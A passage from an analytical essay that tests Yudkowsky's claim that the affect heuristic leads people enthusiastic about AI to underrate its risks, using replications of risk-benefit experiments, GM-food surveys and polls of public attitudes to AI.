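Between the draft and the book, Yudkowsky returned to the same experiments in blog posts for a wider audience. In *The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a reactor that produces less waste than its competitors but is more likely to melt down. People treat these facts as opposing forces because, in a debate, one counts for the reactor and the other against it. But waste and meltdown risk are separate questions, and neither fact makes the other less true. The title contrasts the scales held by the statue of Justice, which can only tip one way or the other, with the notebook he would give Rationality for writing down each fact separately.

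He also says that if people hear that a reactor design produces less waste, they rate a meltdown as less likely. This may well be true, but it is his extension of the finding. Finucane and colleagues never asked their students to compare designs or to estimate the chance of a meltdown, and their finding linked risk to benefit, whereas waste and meltdowns are both risks.

In the comments, a reader named Hal Finney objected that many decisions are yes or no, so people have to combine everything into one score at some point. Yudkowsky replied that the affect heuristic would still make them count the same evidence twice. For example, news that a reactor produces less waste might be worth one point in its favour. If the news also makes a meltdown seem less likely, people add an unjustified second point. Similarly, an enthusiast who hears that AI will speed up medical research might count that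 once as a benefit and again as a reason to feel safe.

Another reader suggested that the inference from waste to safety might be reasonable, because a design that produces less waste is probably newer, and newer reactors are probably safer. A later commenter saw that this explanation could be tested by telling people that both reactors date from the same year. The inference from age would then no longer work, and the cleaner design might even be the less safe one because its engineers had to compromise. A good feeling about the cleaner reactor, however, should persist. This test would help separate feeling from inference, which the original experiment could not do.

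Yudkowsky's *The Affect Heuristic*, a second post from 2007, has the same title as the chapter by Slovic and colleagues. He repeats his claim about time pressure and says it is consistent with a general finding about haste, distraction and poor information. He also describes several other experiments. In one, people would pay more than twice as much to insure a clock with sentimental value as one without, although the policy paid $100 for either. In another, people judged a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people to be more dangerous than one that is 24.14% likely to be fatal. These results suggest that feelings and vivid images can distort judgment, but they do not test whether seeing more benefit makes people see less risk. He does not apply these findings to AI in the post.

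### Runaway enthusiasm

In *Affective Death Spirals*, published on 2 December, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a stronger form of the same problem. He argues that a person who loves a theory uses it to explain more and more things, and counts each explanation as further confirmation. His example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Chemists could use the theory to explain almost any result afterwards, but not to predict it. Each apparent success also feels good, which makes the person want to believe the theory more and look for new places to apply it.

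According to LessWrong, the forum that now hosts his posts, an *affective death spiral* begins when each good thing said about an idea leads, on average, to more than one further good thing. Suppose that each favourable belief leads a person to adopt m others. One belief then produces a total of 1 + m + m² + … beliefs. If m is 0.5, the total levels off at 2, and if m is 0.9, it levels off at 10. Once m reaches 1, the total grows without limit, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The ordinary affect heuristic needs only an m above zero. LessWrong adds that negative beliefs can spiral in the same way.

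Yudkowsky evidently saw the two ideas as connected, since *The Affect Heuristic* comes first in his *Death Spirals*, a collection of posts about hazards for groups that form around exciting ideas. But the two ideas suggest different things about who will underrate the dangers of AI. In the book chapter, people with little information are most at risk, and Yudkowsky corrected his own error through detailed study. A death spiral can happen to someone with plenty of information, and is most likely to happen to someone who thinks about the idea every day and fits everything he learns into it.

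A similar difficulty appears in the chapter, where Yudkowsky reports experiments by Taber and Lodge on gun control and affirmative action. They found that politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning because they had more arguments to use against the other side. If the same is true of AI, years of study could leave an enthusiast more confident and no more worried, depending largely on how he studied. To resist a spiral, Yudkowsky advises treating each additional nice claim as a burden that needs its own evidence, which is harder than reading more.

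### A restatement in 2025

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), the cognitive scientists Roy-Stang and Davies set out to extend Yudkowsky's chapter. They reviewed research on about twenty biases and suggested how each might affect how the public, developers and policymakers judge AI. They write that the affect heuristic could partly explain why both the public and AI experts hold polarized views.

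However, they use the term to mean that people remember emotional events more easily, so a headline about a death or a medical breakthrough has too much influence on how common people think such events are. This claim about memory could explain why someone who has read alarming headlines thinks AI is dangerous, but not why the same person would also think it is useless. They come closer to the original idea when they suggest that people would worry more about a harm from an AI system they disliked than about the same harm from one they liked.

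Roy-Stang and Davies also suggest other factors that could contribute to the pattern Yudkowsky described, if enthusiasts do see less danger in AI. People may copy their peers' views, so those in an optimistic group ignore risks and those in a pessimistic group undervalue benefits. A workplace that constantly promotes the advantages of AI might give employees a favourable attitude before they know enough to judge. A long run of successes might make a rare disaster seem impossible.

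The review proposes experiments on attitudes to AI but presents no new data on those attitudes. In one experiment, people would read headlines, for example that experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10, or that AI could cure most known diseases. Participants would rate their feelings about AI on a seven-point scale before and after, and might also report how much they trusted its development or whether they would invest in it. This would show whether headlines change people's overall attitude, but not whether good news about medicine lowers the perceived risk of AI, because participants would not rate risk and benefit separately. Adding those two questions would make it a version of the 2000 reading experiment, with AI in place of nuclear power.

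## What the prediction claims and what would count against it

Testing Yudkowsky's argument first requires turning it into claims that a survey or experiment could contradict. The table lists five such claims.

| Claim | Place in the 2008 chapter | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People who see more benefit in AI see less risk | Implied | Across people, higher benefit ratings go with lower risk ratings | No correlation, or a positive one |
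| 2. Information about benefits lowers perceived risk | Stated | People picked at random to read about benefits rate the risk lower than people who read something unrelated | Their risk ratings are the same or higher |
| 3. Both of these effects are stronger when time or information is short | Stated | Stronger effects among hurried or poorly informed people | Equal or stronger effects among people with time and knowledge |
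| 4. Few people expect both large benefits and large harms | Stated loosely, as polarized attitudes | Most people expect one without the other | A large share expect both |
| 5. Enthusiasm keeps society's overall sense of danger low | A reader's extension | The public would see clearly more danger if it were less enthusiastic | Most people see great danger anyway, or most dislike AI |

The chapter is most direct about the effects of information. Yudkowsky's phrase "affective polarization" is vaguer, because a public split between people who love AI and people who hate it would be polarized even if both camps thought AI was dangerous.

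If each person judges AI's benefits and risks from one feeling, and people's feelings differ, then people who see more benefit in AI will see less risk, though he doesn't say this himself. The claim about society also requires assumptions about how many enthusiasts there are and how much danger they miss. He comes closest to making that claim in his list of reasons for inaction on existential risks, but he doesn't say how much of the inaction enthusiasm explains.

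### What kind of data each claim needs

Testing whether people who see more benefit in AI see less risk requires asking the same people about each separately. A question about whether AI will do more good than harm measures only the balance between the two. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, has four questions about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks, such as job losses and the manipulation of voters. It keeps these sets separate because benefits and risks need not be opposite ends of one scale.

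An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could detect even the weak average correlation of −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found among unhurried students, because chance alone rarely produces a correlation beyond about ±0.06 in a sample that size. With their 26 students, the corresponding margin for any single hazard was nearly ±0.4.

To test whether benefit information lowers perceived risk, researchers need an experiment with random assignment, like the one with the Oregon students. With AI, benefit information could instead raise perceived risk. A reader who learns that AI can design new medicines may realize that it could also design poisons, and become more worried. If benefit texts regularly had this effect, people would seem to be reasoning from what AI can do, and the claim would be wrong for AI even if it held for nuclear power.

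The claim about limited time and information is the easiest to defend against contrary evidence. If a survey found only a weak inverse relationship between perceived benefit and perceived risk, a defender could reply that the public now knows too much about AI for the affect heuristic to show. To test that reply, researchers would have to measure knowledge separately and check whether the correlation is weaker among well-informed people than among poorly informed people. Comparing the two groups' average ratings isn't enough. *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about using AI chatbots for health questions, found that users of these chatbots saw more benefit in them than non-users did. That difference doesn't show whether perceived benefit and perceived risk are less strongly correlated among users.

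### An inverse relationship in a public that holds both views

Benefit and risk ratings can have a clear inverse relationship even when holding both views is the most common position among the public. An inverse relationship therefore doesn't show that few people hold both views.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 70 expect large benefits from AI and 70 expect large risks. The correlation between the two answers is −0.3. Score each answer 1 for yes and 0 for no. If p is the share who expect large benefits, q is the share who expect large risks and r is the correlation, then

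share holding both = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

The first term is the share who would hold both views if the answers were unrelated, which is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The second term adjusts for the correlation. The square root is 0.21, so the share is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.427, or about 43 people. That leaves 27 who expect only benefits, 27 who expect only risks and 3 who expect neither.

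About 61% of those who expect benefits also expect large risks, compared with 91% of the rest. A pollster could seem to confirm Yudkowsky's argument by reporting only that difference, or to refute it by reporting only the 43%.

If 70 of 100 people see large benefits in AI and 70 see large risks, at least 40 must see both. That is true even when the inverse relationship is as strong as possible, which here means a correlation of −0.43. So whether few people hold both views depends mainly on how common each view is, and only secondarily on how closely the two are linked.

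Genetically modified (GM) food provides a real example. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) used a 1999 survey that asked people in 17 European countries whether they agreed that GM food would benefit many people and that it posed no risk to future generations. The correlation and the two conditional percentages for GM food in the table below are calculated from the four shares the paper reports.

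| | Imaginary AI public | GM food in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Sees both benefit and risk | 43% | 18% |
| Sees only benefit | 27% | 14% |
| Sees only risk | 27% | 62% |
| Sees neither | 3% | 6% |
| Sees risk, among those who see benefit | 61% | 56% |
| Sees risk, among everyone else | 91% | 91% |
| Correlation | −0.30 | −0.41 |

The link between benefit and risk is only a little stronger for GM food than in the imaginary public, but less than half as many people saw both benefit and risk. This is mainly because only 32% of these Europeans saw any benefit. If their answers had been unrelated, 26% would have seen both, so the inverse relationship lowered the share by only 8 percentage points.

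The GM food figures cover 4,524 people and leave out anyone who answered "neutral" or "don't know". Some of those left out may hold both views, because someone torn between hope and worry may well choose the middle of the scale. The share of people counted as holding both views also depends on which ratings count as large. If everyone rated both the benefits and the risks of AI at 6 out of 10, that share would be 100% with a cut-off of 6 and zero with a cut-off of 7.

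A group that sees neither benefit nor risk is also hard to interpret, because its members may simply not care. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Exploring the structure of attitudes toward genetically modified food*, sorted people in Britain into positive, negative, ambivalent and indifferent groups. The groups differed in how favourable they were overall, how involved they felt and how certain they were. A single scale from liking to disliking would put the ambivalent and the indifferent together in the middle, although only the ambivalent see danger.

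### When the pattern is a mistake

An inverse relationship is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose AI would do 10 units of good and no harm if its developers kept control, and 10 units of harm and no good if they lost it. Three people make their forecasts on that basis.

| | Chance that developers keep control | Power of AI | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | as above | 8 | 2 |
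| Eli | 50% | as above | 5 | 5 |
| Farah | 50% | twice as great | 10 | 10 |

Dana expects more good and less harm from AI than Eli does because she is more confident that its developers can control it. She may have no feelings about AI at all. Farah agrees with Eli about control but thinks AI will be twice as powerful, so she expects twice as much good and twice as much harm. Across people, the correlation between expected good and expected harm will be negative if they disagree mostly about control and positive if they disagree mostly about how powerful AI will be.

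Yudkowsky thinks that more powerful technologies bring both larger benefits and harder risks. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who thinks that AI will transform the world and poses no danger. It doesn't follow that the more hopeful of two people should also be the more worried, because they may disagree about how well AI can be controlled rather than how powerful it will be.

The affect heuristic describes a narrower mistake, in which good news makes AI seem safer to a person even though, in her own view, the news has no bearing on safety. Dana would make this mistake if a report about a new drug designed with AI raised her estimate of the chance that AI can be controlled from 80% to 90%, and she could not say why success with drugs should make AI easier to control.

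A survey could check for this mistake by asking people how likely developers are to keep control, then comparing only those who give the same answer. If the inverse relationship disappeared, disagreement about control would be a plausible explanation for it. But people who like AI may think it controllable because they like it. The comparison would then remove the effect of their feelings as well as their reasons, and researchers could mistake a real bias for sound judgment.

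Values can produce the same pattern even when people agree on the facts. Two people may both expect AI to take over most office work. If one sees this as a release from drudgery and the other as mass unemployment, their ratings of benefit and risk will be far apart, though neither has made a factual error. Gaskell and colleagues mention a related idea from the cultural theorists Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, that people's values and the groups they belong to lead them to attend to some hazards and ignore others.

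A personal value can explain an inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit only if it pushes the two ratings in opposite directions. In *LLMs for health*, people on the political left saw more risk in health chatbots than people on the right, but politics is not among the factors that the survey links to perceived benefit. If that holds for AI more widely, political differences would affect how worried people are but do little to explain why those who see more risk see less benefit.

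### Trust as a reason and trust as a feeling

Most people can't inspect a reactor or an AI system, so they have to rely on the companies that build it and the officials who regulate it. Someone who trusts them has reason to expect that the product will work and won't cause a disaster. *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) tested a causal model based on this reasoning, using data on gene technology from 1,001 Swiss citizens. In the model, trust raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk, and those perceptions determine whether people accept the technology.

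Gaskell and colleagues found both halves of this pattern for GM food. They counted how many of three groups (government, industry and shops) each person thought were doing a bad job on biotechnology. For each fewer group a person faulted, the odds of seeing only benefit rather than both benefit and risk rose by about 50%, and the odds of seeing only risk rather than both fell by about 20%. So among people who saw benefits, the more trusting were less likely to see risks as well, and among people who saw risks, the more trusting were more likely to see benefits as well.

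One result from the same analysis fits poorly with the idea that enthusiasm hides danger. Gaskell and colleagues asked people whether technologies such as the internet, nuclear power and space exploration would improve life. Optimists about these technologies were more likely to see benefits in GM food, but among people who saw benefits, optimism made no detectable difference to whether they also saw risks. The test is indirect, because a person can love the internet and dislike GM food. The analysis also held trust constant, which may have removed some of the effect of good feelings.

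Trust is a rival explanation to the affect heuristic only if it doesn't itself come from how people already feel. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports that people's attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted a source of information, rather than the reverse. In *Trust in risk regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British data to compare a model in which trust causes people to accept GM food with one in which trust expresses an acceptance they already feel. The results favoured the second model. Affect accounted for much of the correlation among perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance.

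If trust in AI companies also comes from the feeling that produces people's ratings of risk and benefit, it can't explain away the inverse relationship between those ratings. Even if a survey found that trust statistically explains the whole relationship, the affect heuristic could still be right. Siegrist (2021) later acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Trust and Risk Perception*, noting that most studies of trust are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people.

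The little evidence there is on AI does not settle whether people trust it because they aren't worried or aren't worried because they trust it. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, those who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive trusted ChatGPT most, with an average score of 3.55. Those who thought the effect was both positive and negative averaged 3.02, about the same as the 3.10 of those who thought it was negative. Trust therefore seems to have been linked more to not worrying about AI than to seeing good in it.

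An experiment could test the prediction better by changing people's feelings with something irrelevant to safety. Some participants might watch a product demonstration with pleasant music, and others the same demonstration without music. If the music made people more confident in the company's safety record, their feelings would be influencing their trust.

### Dislike should hide benefits

Finucane and colleagues liken the affect heuristic to the halo effect, in which people who think well of something overall credit it with other good qualities too. A bad overall impression should do the opposite, and in their reading experiment, the high-risk texts did lower perceived benefit. By the same logic, a lecture on how AI might kill everyone could make its audience expect less from AI in medicine.

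GM food may be a case of this. Most of the Europeans in the survey saw risks and no benefits, and Gaskell and colleagues considered whether alarm about the risks had led them to dismiss the benefits. They thought this was possible but preferred a simpler explanation, that shoppers saw no point in the product. People in their discussion groups asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were full of it. Gaskell and colleagues also point to mobile phones, which people used more and more despite frequent warnings about brain damage, because they found them useful.

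The comparison with phones is fair, but it may show only that dislike has less effect on how people judge a benefit when they can see it for themselves. A person who uses a chatbot every day knows whether it helps. Nobody has used the far more powerful systems that Yudkowsky was writing about, so feelings about them could distort estimates of their benefits as easily as estimates of their risks.

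This symmetry makes the claim about society the weakest of the five. If feelings push risk ratings down among people who like AI and up among people who dislike it, the overall effect depends on which group is larger and how strongly its members feel. In a country where most people dislike AI, the affect heuristic would make the public more frightened than it would otherwise be.

Enthusiasm might also have a real effect that is too small to keep the public calm. In the imaginary public of 100, 70 people expected large risks. If enthusiasm were the only reason those who expected large benefits were less worried, then without it they would be as worried as everyone else, and 91 people would expect large risks. Enthusiasm would then have hidden the danger from 21 people, but a large majority would still have seen it. That figure of 21 may be too high, because some of the 30 people who expected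 no large benefits may dislike AI and exaggerate its dangers.

A society can also see the dangers of AI and still press ahead with it. Among Europeans who saw both benefit and risk in GM food, 52% still wanted to encourage it, compared with 81% of those who saw only benefit. Perceived risk made more than twice as much difference to support among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits as among people who saw none. This may be partly because people who saw no benefit gave it little support to begin with, so their support had less room to fall.

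## 2020 to 2022: the psychology is tested again

For two decades, the evidence that news about a technology's benefits changes its perceived risk came mostly from the students in Oregon. Other papers cited the work of Finucane and colleagues more than 3,000 times, but Efendic and colleagues knew of no direct replication of the reading experiment before their own, which appeared online in December 2021 and in print in 2022. They confirmed most of the original result, and their larger sample makes it easier to see where it fails.

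### The reading experiment with 1,552 people

One team recruited Americans and another recruited Britons, both through websites that pay people to take part in research. Both teams preregistered their studies, publishing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They removed some people, including those who had guessed the hypothesis or admitted to not taking the survey seriously. That left 776 participants in each country, for a combined total about seven times that of the original study. Their average age was 39, compared with 21 in Oregon.

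Finucane and colleagues supplied their original texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and the procedure was the same as in Oregon. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for instance, stated that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or running motors.

The British study also had a group that read about both risks and benefits. The researchers left out its 192 members because their answers could not show the effect of one-sided information. The published results therefore don't cover people who get both sides at once, as readers of the news often do.

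Efendic and colleagues first repeated the original analysis. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the changes in the two ratings was −0.87 in the United States and −0.84 in Britain, slightly stronger than in the original. But the correlation doesn't measure how far the ratings moved, and would be the same if every change were a tenth as large.

They then used a mixed-effects model to estimate how much each kind of text changed the ratings while allowing for each participant's habits. If a bored participant rated everything a point lower the second time, a simpler analysis would count her three lower ratings as three separate pieces of evidence about the texts, whereas the model can attribute them to her. It also adjusts for the first ratings, because someone who starts at 9 out of 10 has much less room to go up than down.

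The model similarly treats the technologies as a sample from a wider range of hazards. This is better than ignoring the differences between them, but with only three technologies, the results give little assurance that AI would follow the same pattern.

### Warnings and promises

The table shows the average change in whichever rating the text did not address.

| What the text claimed | Rating it did not address | Change predicted by the affect heuristic | Average change |
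|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went in the predicted direction. The exception followed the low-benefit text, which had also failed for two of the three technologies in Oregon. Participants believed the text, since they rated the benefits considerably lower after reading it, but they did not see the technology as more dangerous.

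Warnings lowered perceived benefit by more than promises lowered perceived risk (1.01 points compared with 0.62). Some of that gap probably comes from differences in people's first ratings. The coefficients that Efendic and colleagues report imply falls of about 0.9 and 0.8 for people with the same first ratings. When the researchers looked only at the high-risk and high-benefit texts, they found no support for a difference in how strongly the two ratings were linked.

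The asymmetry is clearer when each text is compared with its opposite, which removes any change caused merely by answering twice. Changes in perceived benefit differed by 1.75 points between the two texts about risk, while changes in perceived risk differed by only 0.48 points between the two texts about benefit. By this measure, information about risk influenced perceived benefit more than three times as much as information about benefit influenced perceived risk.

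Yudkowsky's argument depends on the weaker of these effects. He worried that hearing about the benefits of AI would make it seem safer, and the replication suggests that it would, but only by about half a point on a ten-point scale. If people respond to AI as they did to nuclear power and food preservatives, hearing about its risks will make it seem less beneficial, and this effect will be larger than the one Yudkowsky worried about.

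Efendic and colleagues offer several explanations for why the low-benefit text failed. Learning that something is not very useful may stir too little feeling to affect other judgments, or people may pay more attention to risk. People may also know that useless things are seldom very dangerous. In that case, participants were combining their feelings about the technology with reasoning about the world.

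### Is feeling the cause?

The replication gives strong evidence that one-sided information affects both ratings, but not that feelings cause this effect. Efendic and colleagues did not measure how participants felt about the technologies. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the texts influenced the second rating partly through the change in the first. This fits the affect heuristic, but it would also happen if readers inferred a technology's usefulness from its risk.

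They mention an even simpler possibility, that people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Someone who hears the words this way is answering nearly the same question twice. She might say AI is "not risky" to mean she approves of it, without any view about how likely an accident is.

The American participants did report their general mood, using one slider for how pleasant they felt and another for how energized. The inverse relationship was stronger among those who felt more pleasant. Efendic and colleagues suggest that happy people may rely more on mental shortcuts. But the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.025 for one of several effects they tested), very few participants felt bad, and an earlier experiment had found that a bad mood strengthened the relationship. A person's mood that day is also different from their feeling about nuclear power. *Associations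 of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), a newer replication of research on emotion and risk, has the same limitation. It added hope to the emotions studied, but as a general trait and not as a feeling about a technology.

In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) compared how feeling and memory affect judgments of risk. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, including homicide, skin cancer and Alzheimer's disease. For each one, participants tried to list either two or eight people they knew, or knew of through others, who had died from it. Half the time they also saw an unpleasant photograph, such as one of a car crash. They then estimated how many Americans die from that cause each year, and how much money the government should spend to save one person from it.

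Participants' median estimate was 30,000 deaths a year when they had to think of eight deaths and 25,000 when they had to think of two. The median amounts of money were $50,000 and $40,000, respectively. The photographs had no detectable effect on either answer. Efendić concluded that memory may matter more than feeling in judgments of risk.

However, the comparison was uneven. The photographs barely changed how people felt, probably because people already feel bad about cancer and murder. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average was 17.4 with a photograph and 18.5 without one. The memory task also had problems. In 63% of cases, participants could not think of anyone who had died from the cause in question, and the request for eight names may have worked partly as a hint that such deaths are common.

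Efendić also found signs that each death people remembered made them feel worse, which in turn raised their estimate. This indirect effect was barely distinguishable from zero, so he calls for further confirmation. The experiment can't show what links risk to benefit, because nobody rated any benefits. Its results do suggest that people may also be calm about AI because hardly anyone can name a person AI has killed.

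### When nobody rates both

Everyone in the replication rated both risk and benefit, which might itself create an inverse relationship. Someone who has just called pesticides dangerous may feel inconsistent calling them useful. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this with young Swedish adults and a list of 64 activities. Of the 575 people in the analysis, 195 rated only the risks, 193 rated only the benefits and 187 rated both. The correlation between risk and benefit across items was −0.86 when separate groups gave the ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both.

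The order or combination of questions therefore can't explain the pattern. But the 1978 survey also used separate groups, and it found almost no correlation. The choice of items probably accounts for much of the difference. The Swedish list included cocaine, smoking and shoplifting, which a later group of students rated as very risky and nearly worthless. It also included reading, resting and drinking water, which they rated as safe and valuable. It had few items like nuclear power or fire fighting, which Americans had rated high in both risk and benefit. Among leisure activities such as chess and watching television, the correlation was only −0.35.

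Skagerlund and colleagues take the result as evidence that people use the affect heuristic throughout everyday life. The data don't establish this, because people who rate cocaine as dangerous and useless may just be right about cocaine. Efendic and colleagues cite the paper as an example of treating an inverse relationship as proof that feeling produced it. The main result in Skagerlund and colleagues' paper is also a correlation across items, not across people.

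### Haste and habits of thought

Yudkowsky also relied on the time-pressure experiment, in which the inverse relationship was stronger among students with little time. Efendic and colleagues did not repeat it, and nobody else seems to have published a direct replication as of October 2026. The original experiment was too small to precisely measure its most striking result, the difference in the average correlation across people. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size for a single hazard, researchers would need about 220 people in each group, but Finucane and colleagues had fewer than 30.

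*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, from 2026, examines haste in a different kind of judgment. It concerns the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. Time pressure made the effect larger. Hurried participants also searched less of the available information and looked mostly at whatever fitted the way the choice was presented. Haste can therefore make judgments more one-sided by limiting what people take in, whether or not they rely more on feeling. The Australian students saw only the name of each hazard, but they may similarly have cut short a search through memory.

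In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues compared people who habitually think in different ways. They gave 41 university students a set of mental tests, including the cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

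The researchers also calculated each student's correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the 64 activities. It averaged −0.54 and was weaker among students who did better on the puzzles. After allowing for general intelligence, higher puzzle scores still went with a weaker inverse relationship, with a correlation of 0.32. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.57, and Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution. They also tested seven other abilities, which raises the odds of finding a link by chance.

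A much larger survey suggests the opposite. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) asked 3,228 Swedes to rate the harms and benefits of vaccines, pesticides, food additives and two kinds of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They expected the inverse relationship to be weaker among people who enjoy it more, but it was stronger. For harm and benefit to humans, the correlations across people were between −0.39 and −0.60 in the group that most enjoyed effortful thinking, and between +0.34 and +0.44 in the group that enjoyed it least.

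The positive correlations may come from careless answers. On a scale from 1 to 11, the group with the lowest need for cognition gave every technology average ratings between 6.4 and 7.5 for both harm and benefit. It rated vaccines almost as harmful to the environment as pesticides (6.7 and 7.5), whereas the other group rated them much less harmful (4.2 and 8.2). The need for cognition scale may have grouped careless respondents together. Of its 30 statements, 18 express a dislike of thinking, so a person who mildly agreed with everything would score 84, which is low enough for the bottom group. That person may well give high ratings for both harm and benefit too.

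The result for people who enjoy thinking is harder to dismiss. They were under no time pressure, yet their correlations were stronger than the average among the Australians who had to answer quickly. The British survey of unlawful file sharing had found much weaker correlations under similarly relaxed conditions. So the strength of the inverse relationship evidently depends on much more than how long people have to answer.

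Feeling may not explain the Swedish result either. If liking or disliking a technology causes the gap between people's ratings of its harms and benefits, people who feel neutral about it should rate the two much the same, as Alhakami and Slovic had found. But Sleboda and Lagerkvist found a wide gap among neutral people who enjoyed thinking. This is only indirect evidence, because they measured general attitude as a stand-in for feeling. Still, people who enjoy thinking may have formed a firm view of a technology by studying it, then answered both questions from that view.

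### The premises of the 2008 argument

Of Yudkowsky's claims, the one about information now has the best support. Information about benefits changed perceived risk in a large sample from two countries, with an analysis fixed in advance. It is still uncertain how long the effect lasts and whether it extends to a technology, such as AI, that people have heard described as both a cure for disease and a threat to humanity.

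His claim about time still depends on one experiment with 54 students. The main evidence that people rely more on feeling when they know little is still Ganzach's study of familiar and unfamiliar investments, because neither the replication nor the Swedish surveys varied how much people knew. The survey by Sleboda and Lagerkvist gives some reason to doubt that more thought would weaken the relationship. If enthusiasts for AI are people who enjoy thinking about it, giving them more time may not make them more worried.

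The first step of his argument, that one good or bad feeling produces both judgments, remains plausible but unproven.

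## 2017 to 2026: how many people expect both benefit and harm from AI

Opinion polls can test two parts of the prediction: that few people expect both large benefits and large harms from AI, and that enthusiasm keeps society's overall sense of danger low. They can't test another part, that one feeling produces people's judgments of both risk and benefit.

Many polls give only separate totals for the people who expect benefit from AI and the people who expect harm. Unless those totals add up to more than 100%, they don't show whether anyone expects both, so the pollster must compare each person's answers to the two questions.

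### What people thought before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky's argument was about people with little information, and the public knew little about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,700 American adults in February and March 2020. On average, respondents answered about four of nine factual questions about AI correctly. Fewer than 15% felt mostly or very informed about the science behind AI, its uses, its regulation or its effects on society.

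Of these poorly informed people, 76% expected AI to be at least somewhat risky for democratic society, and 65% expected it to be at least somewhat beneficial. Calice and colleagues report only the separate totals, but these add up to 141%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 41% of the sample must have expected both risk and benefit.

That is a large overlap, though "somewhat" is a low threshold. Americans did not worry much about AI compared with other dangers. *Appendix C* to Zhang and Dafoe's (2019) report on American attitudes lists how likely and how serious people thought various global risks were. On average, they put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 50% for the spread of infectious diseases and 68% for cyber attacks. They also rated the size of AI's impact lower (2.29) than that of infectious diseases (2.69) or weapons of mass destruction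 (3.04).

People gave almost identical ratings to synthetic biology, the engineering of living things (45% and 2.33). Both technologies were unfamiliar and had not yet done anyone much visible harm. That probably explains the ratings better than the idea, which a reader might take from Yudkowsky's chapter, that hopes for AI had dulled the sense of danger.

The 2020 survey also provides a rough check on how information affects people's views of AI. In the table below, the better-informed groups are both more favourable to AI and more wary of it.

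| Group in 2020 | Supports the use of AI | Expects unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pays little or no attention to science and technology news | 25% | 55% |
| Pays quite a bit or a lot of attention | 63% | 77% |
| No education beyond high school | 35% | 57% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 58% | 82% |
| Income under $30,000 | 38% | 59% |
| Income over $100,000 | 62% | 82% |

Many less educated people had no opinion on AI. Among people with no education beyond high school, 40% neither agreed nor disagreed that they supported the use of AI, compared with 26% of graduates. On unintended consequences, the figures were 33% and 14%. If people with little information judged AI by a single feeling, the less educated should have been split between those who liked it and those who feared it.

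This is only indirect evidence against the prediction. An unintended consequence can be good, and group percentages don't show whether the graduates who supported AI were the same ones who expected trouble. Some older data also fit the prediction. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report, cites a 2017 European survey in which better-educated people tended to think better of AI's effect on society and were less likely to believe that it takes people's jobs. A general liking for AI could explain both answers, but so could the fact that educated people had less reason to fear for their own jobs in 2017.

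### Sorting the public into groups

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) used the 2020 survey to look for people who expected both benefit and harm from AI. They applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that searches for a few typical patterns of answers and estimates which pattern each person fits best. On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), participants had rated five possible benefits of AI, such as a stronger economy and better health, and five possible harms, such as lost jobs and threats to personal liberty.

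The analysis produced five groups. The negative group thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and the ambivalent group expected plenty of both. The tepid group saw slightly more benefit than risk, the ambiguous group saw moderate amounts of each, and the indifferent group saw little of either. In a later dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) puts the negative group at 33% of the public and the ambivalent group at 29%.

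No group expected high benefits and low risks. This fits poorly with the idea that feeling polarizes attitudes to unfamiliar technologies, which predicts one camp that sees mostly benefit and another that sees mostly danger. A large group did see mostly danger, but the closest match to the enthusiastic camp was the tepid group. Nearly three in ten people expected both benefit and danger, at a time when most of the public knew little about AI.

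However, the method finds common patterns, so it could miss a small number of carefree enthusiasts by placing them in a larger group. The ten outcomes also included nothing like the catastrophes Yudkowsky had in mind. A person in the ambivalent group might have been thinking about medical advances and job losses, and never have considered that AI could escape human control.

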